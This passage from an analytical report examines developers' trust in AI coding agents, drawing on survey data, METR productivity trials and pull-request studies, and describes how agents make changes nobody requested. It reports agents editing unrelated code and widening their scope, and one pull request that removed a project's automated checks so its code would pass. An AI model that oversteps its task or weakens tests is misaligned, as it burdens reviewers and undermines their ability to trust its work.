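The next survey ran for seven weeks and drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow published the results on 6 October 2026 and announced that more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI's output. This time people had chosen among statements about when they trusted it:

| Answer in 2026 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 6,872 | 48.0% |
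| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four rows:

48.0 + 16.3 + 16.3 + 6.6 = 87.2%.

This total includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work. Counting only those who trust it for many tasks gives 16.3 + 6.6 = 22.9% of the same 14,304 people. Both totals are correct, but they give very different impressions of how much developers trust AI.

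The new wording rules out a direct comparison with 2025. A developer who finds AI useful but reads every diff because the code often contains mistakes might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the closest statement is that she trusts the output when she can easily verify it, which puts her among the trusting 87% even though her opinion and habits haven't changed.

Other changes also make the two years hard to compare. The 2026 question was about "output" in general rather than its accuracy, mentioned agents as well as tools, and had no neutral answer. At most 0.5% of those who answered were non-users, compared with about a fifth in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. Only 46% of participants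 answered the trust question, down from 68%.

The new question is more informative about 2026 than the old one, though. The largest group of developers said their trust depends on checking the output, and very few said they trust AI with important decisions. Checking works better for some kinds of AI output than others. A developer can run a function to see whether it works, but may not think to look for a changed file elsewhere in the project, and can't undo a deletion by inspecting it afterwards.

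According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of respondents who developed with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew, and 61% used it to debug. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, where the reported mistakes at PocketOS and Amazon did damage.

### Favourable views since 2024

Stack Overflow kept the question about favourable views nearly the same, so the answers are easier to compare over time:

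| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Unfavourable | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Who apparently answered | Users and people planning to use AI | Nearly everyone | Almost only users |

The description of the 2026 group is inferred from the number of responses. The question drew 14,428 answers, about as many as the trust question, and hardly any non-users answered the trust question.

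Favourable views fell by about ten points between 2024 and 2026, and unfavourable views more than tripled. Those two years are a better comparison than 2025 and 2026, because AI users dominated both groups. Stack Overflow presented the 62% as a rise in favour that came with heavier use, but if most non-users had dropped out since 2025, that alone should have raised the figure by more than two points.

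That is firmer evidence that opinion really cooled than the much-quoted drop between 2024 and 2025, though it doesn't show when. It also doesn't mean that individual developers changed their minds, because AI use spread in those two years, sometimes under pressure from managers, and people who would have avoided the tools in 2024 may have become reluctant users by 2026. At the same time, the share of very favourable answers rose from 23% in 2025 to 32% in 2026, and 71% of daily users were at least somewhat favourable.

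Stack Overflow's survey sample has been shrinking. *New data from Stack Overflow shows widening gap* (2024), published by the site's owner, Prosus, reported over 65,000 participants in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2026. AI may have contributed, since 64% of respondents in 2026 said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Developers who now take all their questions to an AI are less likely to see a survey invitation on the site, and they are presumably among the people who trust AI most. The results may therefore overrepresent sceptics, perhaps more each year.

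### Surveys with other samples

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, surveyed 24,534 developers from April to June 2025, almost the same period as Stack Overflow's survey. According to JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025), the company removed suspicious responses, such as those completed too quickly, and weighted the rest to make them more representative. Its own customers may still have been overrepresented.

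The five most common concerns about AI that JetBrains reported were inconsistent code quality, limited understanding of complex code, privacy and security, harm to developers' own skills, and lack of context awareness. Agents that exceed their instructions were not among the five. An agent that doesn't understand the surrounding code might well change too much of it, but it might just as easily make a mistake in the code it was asked to change. Developers in the JetBrains survey, like those in Stack Overflow's, therefore worried mostly about the quality of the code.

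Surveys that measured trust gave answers from almost none to almost everyone, depending largely on what they counted:

| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar, 2026 report | Do not fully trust AI code to be functionally correct | 96% |
| DORA, 2024 | Trust AI-generated code "a lot" or "a great deal" | 24% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Highly or somewhat trust the accuracy of the output | 33% |
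| Solidity, 2025 | Express distrust in the output | 45% |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Trust the output in at least some circumstances | 87% |

Sonar's finding that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code is the least informative of the survey results, though it sounds the most alarming. Few programmers would fully trust a colleague's code either, which is why teams review it. Sonar also sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if people worry about code quality. Its finding that only 48% always check AI-assisted code before committing it to version history is more informative, because it shows that many developers use code they don't fully trust without checking it every time.

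DORA, Google's research programme on how software teams work, used a stricter measure than Stack Overflow, and its 2024 figure of 24% counts only strong trust. Workday's *Trust Engineering as a New Discipline for Builders* quotes later figures, apparently from DORA's 2025 survey, in which 24% again reported strong trust and 30% trusted AI little or not at all. If the attribution is right, strong trust in DORA's sample didn't fall between 2024 and 2025, which is evidence against the supposed collapse in trust. Workday then cites the PocketOS deletion as proof that the concern was valid, although people can distrust AI-generated code without worrying that it will delete a database.

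The Solidity survey is a useful comparison because its respondents do such specialized work. Solidity is a language for programs that run on blockchains, where a bug can cost users money they may never recover. Of 1,095 respondents, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in its output, almost the same as Stack Overflow's 46%. The match could be a coincidence because the samples are so different, but the survey again shows that developers regularly use tools they distrust.

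Surveys can disagree just as much about simple facts. In April 2026, 50% of respondents to a small Stack Overflow survey used agents at work at least weekly. JetBrains (2026) put the figure at 90% of professional developers in May to July. Stack Overflow's respondents included students and executives, but the figure was only 51% even among its full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the behind-the-scenes parts of an application. Agent use was growing quickly, but it could hardly have risen 40 points in a few weeks, so differences in recruitment and wording must account for most of the gap. The gap is about four times the size of the fall in trust that made headlines in 2025.

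Use nonetheless grew a great deal in both companies' data. The same JetBrains respondents estimated that agents had written about 47% of their work code in the previous month (JetBrains, 2026). That number is approximate, since the average shares for agent-written, AI-assisted and handwritten code add up to 112%.

### What developers allow agents to do

Stack Overflow also ran two smaller surveys in 2026. The February survey was about learning, and Stack Overflow designed it with OpenAI, which has an interest in the subject. Of almost 900 respondents, 58% used AI at work every day, up from 47% in the 2025 survey. Lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI, cited by 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users.

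The April survey was more relevant to overreach. Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026) invited readers of the company's blog to describe how much independence they gave agents, and 1,100 people responded. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. It also reports that 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely unattended.

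Concern about agents eased as their use grew. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026. For security and privacy, the share fell from 56% to 44%. A small survey of blog readers can't establish a trend across the profession, but these answers don't fit the idea that developers steadily lost trust in agents as they used them more.

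Some of the 60% who blocked unapproved changes may have watched an agent rewrite half a project, while others may have been following company rules or had read about Replit. None of these surveys asked developers whether an agent had changed something they hadn't requested, or whether they trusted it less afterwards. In the sessions Tang and colleagues recorded, about a tenth of developers' objections concerned an agent going beyond the stated scope. This is better evidence of how often the problem occurs, but it doesn't show how the same developers would have answered a survey about trust.

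## The work of reviewing code written by agents

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, the largest group of developers trusted AI output only when they could easily verify it. Unrequested changes make verification harder because reviewers normally compare a diff with the request behind it, and the request doesn't cover those changes.

### Why an unrequested change takes so long to review

A reviewer first has to notice that the agent made a change that wasn't part of the task. They then have to work out why the agent made it, check the code that depends on it, and separate it from the change they wanted.

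Suppose the owner of the invented online shop asks an agent to correct the delivery charge for heavy parcels, and the correction takes 20 lines. In a second version, the agent also makes three changes nobody requested, as it did with the date format, and these add 40 lines. The reviewer reads 10 lines a minute and needs 5 minutes per change to check the code that depends on it. In the second version, she also needs 3 minutes per unrequested change to work out why it is there, 4 minutes to sort the lines by purpose, and 6 minutes to split the diff so that anyone can later undo one change without the others.

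| Step | Small diff (20 lines) | Sprawling diff (60 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lines | 2 min | 6 min |
| Sort them by purpose | 0 min | 4 min |
| Work out why the unrequested changes are there | 0 min | 9 min |
| Check the code that depends on each change | 5 min | 20 min |
| Split the diff | 0 min | 6 min |
| Total | 7 min | 45 min |

The sprawling diff has three times as many lines but takes more than six times as long to review. Length explains only part of the difference, since on the same assumptions a 60-line diff that made only the requested change would take 11 minutes. If the reviewer rejects the three extra changes without examining them, she saves 24 minutes, but the review still takes 21.

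*Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026), which proposes a different way of submitting agents' work, makes a similar argument about large patches from outside contributors. The paper says the hard work is reconstructing the problem behind a patch and deciding whether the project should take responsibility for the solution. The diff preserves only the final result, without the failed attempts and added constraints that led to it.

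Reviewers also need to know about code that the diff doesn't show. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the codebase outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method misses many references. In one example, the reviewer of an agent's documentation update pointed out a more commonly used function in a file the agent hadn't touched. Such comments were more common in larger codebases. People's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so this part of the work isn't specific to agents.

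### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Developers usually check an agent's output themselves before a colleague sees it. In July 2025, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published an experiment that recorded how much time this took (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

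The developers chose 246 real tasks from their projects, averaging two hours each, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developers could use AI. On 136 tasks they could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and on the other 110 they could use no generative AI. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the editor and models that Cursor's forum users were arguing about at the time. They reported their own working times and recorded their screens.

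The trial measured the relative change in completion time,

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

with an adjustment for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. A negative value means that AI saved time. The forecasts and the result were far apart:

| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
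| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The developers mistakenly believed that AI had helped, which suggests that surveys asking people how much time AI saves them may be unreliable. That belief may also explain why they kept using AI when they were free to stop.

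In usable recordings of 44 tasks with AI allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up.

Checking the AI's code takes 9% of developers' time, which isn't enough to account for the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, the measured effect makes it 119 minutes with AI, and 9% of that is about 11 minutes. Without the checking, the task would still take 108 minutes. The 9% doesn't include testing and debugging, though, which the researchers put in a separate category, and a developer who spends an hour on a failed attempt loses more than the time it takes to read the code.

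Some developers described unrequested edits. One said the AI had made "some weird changes in other parts of the code" that took time to find and remove. Another said it had failed to apply the right edits and "started editing random other parts of the file". Becker and colleagues treated these comments as evidence that AI tools struggle in large codebases. They didn't measure how much time developers lost to such edits, so the trial can't show what share of the slowdown, if any, came from overeager changes.

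"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" examined whether AI led developers to take on more work than they had planned. AI slowed down the developers who thought it had done so less than it slowed down the others. Developers also wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task when they were allowed to use AI, but that difference could be due to chance. In any case, a developer who decides to add a feature because AI makes it easy is expanding the scope deliberately, which is different from an agent doing so without asking.

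Becker and colleagues cautioned that their result applied to experts working on mature projects they knew well. They expected AI might help a good deal in small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial timed only the people who wrote the changes, not the colleagues who reviewed them.

### METR's newer results

The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that allowing AI reduced completion time for those ten by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

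Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, and METR warned that the experiment was no longer measuring the right thing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would probably have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off other developers. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

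METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. The short summary in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) was worded more confidently and described the acceleration as "material".

In a later survey, published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and had tripled their speed. Looking back, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value, but its developers had also overestimated how much AI helped them. METR's own staff, who knew about that overestimate, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

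No later measurement is as reliable as the 2025 trial was for its own time and setting. AI probably now saves many developers time overall, even counting the time they spend checking its output, but nobody has reliably measured how much. Neither the follow-up nor the survey separately measured the time lost to unrequested changes.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

On a team, somebody other than the author usually has to review the code too. Most research on this step uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub between January and August 2025. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 of them from projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, used a similar selection but left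 out pull requests that were still open:

| Author of the pull request | Merged, as a share of all | Merged, as a share of those closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| People | not reported | 82.6% |

The differences between the columns come from the open pull requests. The table is not a fair ranking of the agents, because people use them for different jobs in different projects. Ehsani and colleagues found that merge rates also vary with the type of work. Projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make software faster.

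*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without an agent. Projects merged 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of those merged, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the others needed no revision. Both groups typically changed two files, but the agent's pull requests added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the others. The agent's pull requests also had longer descriptions, with a median of 355 words compared with 56, which may help reviewers but also gives them more to read.

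Watanabe and colleagues also found that 39.9% of a sample of Claude Code's merged pull requests served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the developers' own. The three most common combinations paired tests with a feature, a restructuring or a bug fix, and many developers would want those tests. The difference could still come from an agent that adds extra work to every request, but the researchers didn't have the original prompts, so they couldn't tell which additions the developers had requested.

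The time taken to merge a pull request is a poor measure of the work involved. Claude Code's pull requests took a median of 1.23 hours, compared with 1.04 for the matched ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports a much larger gap in the other direction for changes meant to make software faster, with a median of 0.03 hours for agents and 2.65 for people. Since 0.03 hours is less than two minutes, many of the agents' changes probably received little or no review after submission, although a developer may have checked them beforehand.

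Other studies also found few traces of human review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 364 merged pull requests by agents, each with at least one comment from a person. In 79.1% of them, no reviewer visibly asked for a revision or made one. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), among agents' pull requests that had a recorded review, 57.6% were reviewed only by AI agents and 8.1% only by people. The share reviewed only by people was 25.2% for people's pull requests in the same projects. A maintainer can read a diff without leaving a comment, so these figures understate human review by an unknown amount.

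Review conversations about AI-written code seem to take slightly longer when they happen. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a split between pull requests that projects merge instantly and those that go through repeated failed revisions. An average across both groups would understate how much work the second one causes.

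The agent-written changes that projects accept don't appear to be especially faulty. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs at a similar or lower rate, and most other differences were small.

### Why projects reject them

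Few rejections clearly involve changes outside the request. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests by agents and found these main causes:

| Cause of rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody engaged with it meaningfully | 228 |
| Another pull request already did the work | 142 |
| It failed the project's automatic checks | 99 |
| The project didn't want the feature, or the changes were excessive | 24 |
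| The agent didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 |

The fourth category, 4% of the sample, is the closest to overreach. In one case, a maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review", and asked for smaller pull requests. Other cases involve features that a contributor may have asked the agent to build without checking whether the project wanted them. If so, the agent stayed within its user's request, but the maintainer still received a feature they didn't ask for.

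Nakashima and colleagues found that "too large" was a reason for rejecting 8 of 545 pull requests by agents and none of 109 by people. If the true rate were the same for both, a sample of 109 would contain no such case about one time in five. The difference is therefore weak evidence that size is a special problem with agents, even though Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to be somewhat larger than merged ones.

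Rejections aren't a reliable measure of an agent's mistakes either. Peralta and colleagues attributed only 35.7% of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had to do with the project's workflow, such as duplicates or pull requests that people had opened as tests, and the rest had no visible explanation. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 67.9% of their sample.

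These studies probably miss much of the overreach that reviewers deal with. A developer may remove a stray edit before submitting the code, or a reviewer may ask for its removal and then merge the rest. Both take extra work, but the pull request is still recorded as successful, as it is when nobody notices the edit. The low numbers in the rejection studies show only that overreach is seldom the stated reason for refusing a change, not that it seldom happens.

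### How open-source maintainers responded

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, began restricting contributions in early 2026. They often work unpaid, and strangers can send them as much code as they like. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes reviewers' time and expertise as a limited shared resource. Contributors who don't check their own code use up some of that resource by leaving the checking to a reviewer.

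Steve Ruiz runs tldraw, a toolkit for making digital whiteboards. In January 2026 he announced that the project would automatically close all pull requests from outside contributors because of an influx of low-quality AI submissions. Ruiz (2026) explained in *Stay away from my trash!* on 17 January that he did not object to AI-written code as such. "We already accept code written with AI," he wrote, and he used AI tools himself.

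That month, Mitchell Hashimoto, the founder of the terminal program Ghostty, introduced permanent bans for people who submitted bad AI-generated code, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. By February the project was moving to requiring contributors to have an invitation.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January. The programme had paid people for reporting security flaws, and AI had helped them produce a flood of mostly useless reports. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling quotes Stenberg's complaint that these reporters "try too hard to twist whatever they find" into a critical flaw and rarely help to improve curl. Geerling, who manages more than 300 open-source projects, had also seen an increase in poor AI pull requests.

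GitHub added an option in February that lets projects turn off pull requests entirely. Its *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) acknowledges that a contributor may get the credit while "the maintainer gets the maintenance burden". The company has interests on both sides, since it depends on maintainers but also sells a coding agent and an AI reviewer.

Some projects went further later in the year and stopped accepting outside code. The web browser Ladybird closed public pull requests on 5 June, according to codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*. The same blog lists OpenAI's Codex among the projects that had already stopped taking outside code, so even the developer of a leading coding agent didn't want to review everything strangers sent.

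Most written policies are more permissive. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, which found that 118 had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

### Poor submissions and overreach

The maintainers' statements are mainly about the number of poor submissions and don't describe agents exceeding their instructions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) provides a way to check that number. It searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop" (low-quality AI output) or something similar, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and was 335 in July.

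That is a minimum, because many projects don't label such pull requests. The increase may partly reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop". Two projects accounted for about 42% of the total, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

Most of the flagged pull requests were small, which suggests that sprawling changes weren't the main complaint. The median was 33 added lines and two changed files, slightly smaller than for the Claude Code pull requests in Watanabe and colleagues' study. A few enormous ones raised the average to 1,414 added lines.

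The maintainers' reasons point the same way. Among the most common were breaches of the project's AI policy (141 pull requests), changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122) and the simple judgment that the code looked AI-generated (117). The reasons closest to overreach were these:

- An unreasonable size applied to 37, though this includes changes that were too small.
- Another 46 tried to fix a fault that never occurs, or added a feature nobody had discussed.
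- In 49, parts of the change didn't fit together or didn't match the description.

Even if all of these were cases of overreach and none overlapped, they would make up about 7% of the 1,779 pull requests whose discussions the researchers could read. Many of the others had no stated reason, so the real share could be higher. In one of a few cases with clear warning signs, someone submitted a change that removed the project's automatic checks so that the code would pass. Raskin and colleagues thought the contributor might have lost control of an agent.

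A small change that does only what was asked can still waste a maintainer's time if the person who submitted it doesn't understand it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience and found that they didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle. Their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence of testing, and somebody who would answer questions and maintain the code later. The researchers call the work that reviewers inherit when these are missing "reviewability debt", and an agent that stays within scope removes one part of it.

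Inside companies, the reviewer usually knows the author and can ask what they wanted, but checking can fall behind there too. Fewer than half of the developers surveyed by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, always checked AI-assisted code before committing it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) summarizes academic research which found that open-source projects received more contributions after adopting GitHub Copilot, but that people also spent more time coordinating how to integrate them.

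### Tests, smaller tasks and AI reviewers

People who are optimistic about coding agents often reply that reviewers don't need to read everything. Automated tests can catch errors, developers can give agents smaller tasks, and another AI can do a first review.

Tests save reviewers some work. Ehsani and colleagues found that each additional failed check reduced the odds of a merge by about 15%, so projects are already using these checks to filter agents' code. A maintainer can reject a change without reading it if it doesn't build. But a passing test doesn't show that anyone asked for the change, and an agent that can edit the tests can also weaken them. The reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted evidence beyond passing automatic checks.

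Smaller tasks should help more with overreach, because a stray edit stands out in a short diff. The link between size and rejection supports this, but large changes also tend to be harder, which could explain the link. In METR's trial, however, developers had split their work into tasks of two hours or less where they could, and AI still slowed them down. A short request may also produce a long diff if the agent adds changes nobody requested.

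The best evidence on AI reviewers comes from Xu and colleagues, who studied the version of Copilot that reviews pull requests, which GitHub released in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers who began using it with others who hadn't, across 3,937 projects over two years. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, and each pull request received about 14% more review comments. The number of pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell below that of the comparison group, while the number from automated accounts kept rising.

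Copilot did seem to speed up individual reviews. At any given moment, an open pull request from a human account was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it. This advantage shrank slowly as pull requests grew. By Xu and colleagues' estimates, it would disappear only for a pull request with about 130 times as many added lines as the average.

Pull requests from automated accounts took longer to merge when Copilot had reviewed them, but this is weak evidence about coding agents. Most of those accounts were older programs that follow fixed rules, such as those that update software libraries. Only 13 of the 119 accounts were AI agents, and they submitted 1.7% of all the pull requests. Many agents work through their users' own accounts, so their code would have counted as human. Maintainers also chose whether to adopt Copilot, and those who expected more work may have been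 more likely to adopt it.

An AI reviewer can also cause the problem it is supposed to catch. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which one AI reviews a coding agent's work and a second criticizes the review. In one task, the agent had to add an option to an astronomy library's table-writing code. Working alone, it made a 24-line change that passed the hidden tests. When it used the review system, the review included a question about what would happen if a user called the table-reading function separately, which had nothing to do with the request. The critic did not object to the question, and the agent wrote a new reading function and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line change failed the tests.

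This is a single case, and the same system helped on other tasks by directing the agent to the real bug. Human reviewers also ask for extras. *Adversarial Review* suggests that future versions should explicitly require the AI reviewers to stay within the scope of the request, just as they must already support their objections with evidence. Without such a rule, an AI reviewer that looks for anything that could be better has little reason to tell an agent to leave working code alone.

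## Whether developers gave agents less freedom

A developer who catches an agent overreaching can stop using it, give it smaller, more exact tasks, or check its actions one at a time. Suppose the agent in the invented online shop has restyled the orders page without asking. For the next job, the owner could write the code herself, tell the agent to change only one named function, or turn off auto-approve so that the agent has to ask before every edit.

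She can also tighten one of these limits while loosening another. Once she has named the function, she may let the agent work unattended while she answers customers. So neither the number of people who use agents nor the number who approve every step shows how much freedom the agents have.

### Tasks that developers kept for themselves

Developers as a group kept using agents. Stack Overflow and JetBrains both recorded heavy use in 2026, and Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Figures like these can rise while some people quit, and they include people whose employers told them to use agents.

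Many of those who used agents still kept some work for themselves. In a survey from August to October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, asked 99 experienced developers which tasks they preferred to do with agents and which without. They then counted how many respondents had described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for an agent:

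| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Fitting new code into existing code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic and work that needs specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Deployment infrastructure | 3 | 8 |
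| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

Respondents gave agents work that was dull or easy to specify, and kept for themselves work that required knowledge of the business or where a mistake could have serious consequences. No respondent said agents were suited to working entirely on their own. One wrote that they did everything with an agent's help but always read the output and steered the agent.

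Respondents answered in their own words, so the counts are minimums. Eight of the 99 said they kept high-stakes work away from agents, but others may have done so without mentioning it. The limits on what respondents gave agents were also changing. One said they had needed to break tasks into small pieces a few months earlier to get good results, but found newer models surprisingly good at larger tasks.

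### Smaller and more exact tasks

Huang and colleagues also watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each and interviewed them afterwards. The developers had a median of nine years' professional experience and brought their own tasks, such as debugging a data pipeline or adding a login system. Eleven controlled the design, either by writing the plan or by revising the agent's draft. The other two were only debugging.

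They then gave the agent a small part of the plan at a time. Two had worked with an agent on plans of more than 70 steps, but never let it carry out more than six at once. The typical participant's prompts led to an average of 1.8 steps each. One prompt described a new scoring feature in detail, listed three steps for building it, and told the agent to do only the first.

Participants differed more in how they checked the results:

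- Nine, all working on familiar kinds of task, carefully reviewed every change.
- Three, all on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code. They followed the agent's decisions and tested the program, and two of them refused to let the agent install packages it had chosen.
- One wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the codebase. It changed a file he was editing anyway, and he remarked, "well, that's not nice".

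The paper's title is a little too strong. The three who might not have read the code came fairly close to vibe coding in the strict sense, though they still tested the program and watched what the agent did. All 13 kept some control over the work, most often by reading every line.

The study provides some evidence that overreach contributed to this caution. Eight of the 13 said agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages. A survey respondent had seen an agent change many more details than the task required. Another warned that without specific instructions, an agent can go so far off course that fixing its work takes more time than the agent saved.

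But Huang and colleagues give other reasons why professionals avoid vibe coding, all of which would apply even to an agent that never exceeded its instructions. Their participants cared about engineering principles that are hard to convey to an agent, and they were building products that other people depended on. They already knew what the software had to do, so there was little to explore. Failures in unfamiliar areas could also take a long time to fix.

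The study also can't show that developers had become stricter, because they were observed only once. Much of this control may be old habit, since planning and code review long predate agents. The participants weren't disillusioned with agents either. Survey respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at an average of 5.1 out of 6.

That enthusiasm partly reflects how the researchers recruited respondents. They emailed 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, received 249 replies and analysed 99. People who had given up on agents were unlikely to be included. The 13 developers who agreed to be watched while they worked may also have been more careful than usual.

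Interviews by Microsoft researchers come closer to showing why individual developers tightened their limits on agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent to itself. The problem was inconsistency rather than overreach, as the agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere, leaving the project muddled.

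Another developer did complain that after half an hour or an hour, an agent "starts doing random things. Things I didn't even ask." This developer kept a deny list of actions the agent may never take, and added to it anything they never wanted the agent to delete. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers set such limits based on failures they had experienced or could imagine. Some spent a lot of time on this, while one admitted they had barely touched the default settings.

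Many of the interviewees split their work into small tasks that they could test separately and that affected only a few files or functions. One explained that an agent has little room for error if the developer specifies exactly what a function should receive and return. If the instructions are less precise, the agent has to make decisions without information about the rest of the application.

Developers seem to have relied on these small tasks instead of close supervision. Interviewees rarely watched an agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because each task was short and simple enough to check at the end. When an agent went wrong partway through, attempts to correct it often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

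Some developers gave agents far more freedom on prototypes. One who needed only a demonstration, and didn't care about the design, was "okay with letting the agent just run wild". Others gave agents more freedom because they knew too little to do otherwise. One said they usually had to trust the model when it used a library they had never worked with. The three participants in the Huang study who might not have read the code were in a similar position. Developers may therefore be giving agents the most freedom where they are least able to spot an unrequested change.

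Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same large company as the researchers, which limits how far these findings apply elsewhere. They also had generous budgets for AI use. A developer who pays for every failed attempt might plan more carefully, or might skip the extra rounds of planning to save money.

### Approving and interrupting an agent's actions

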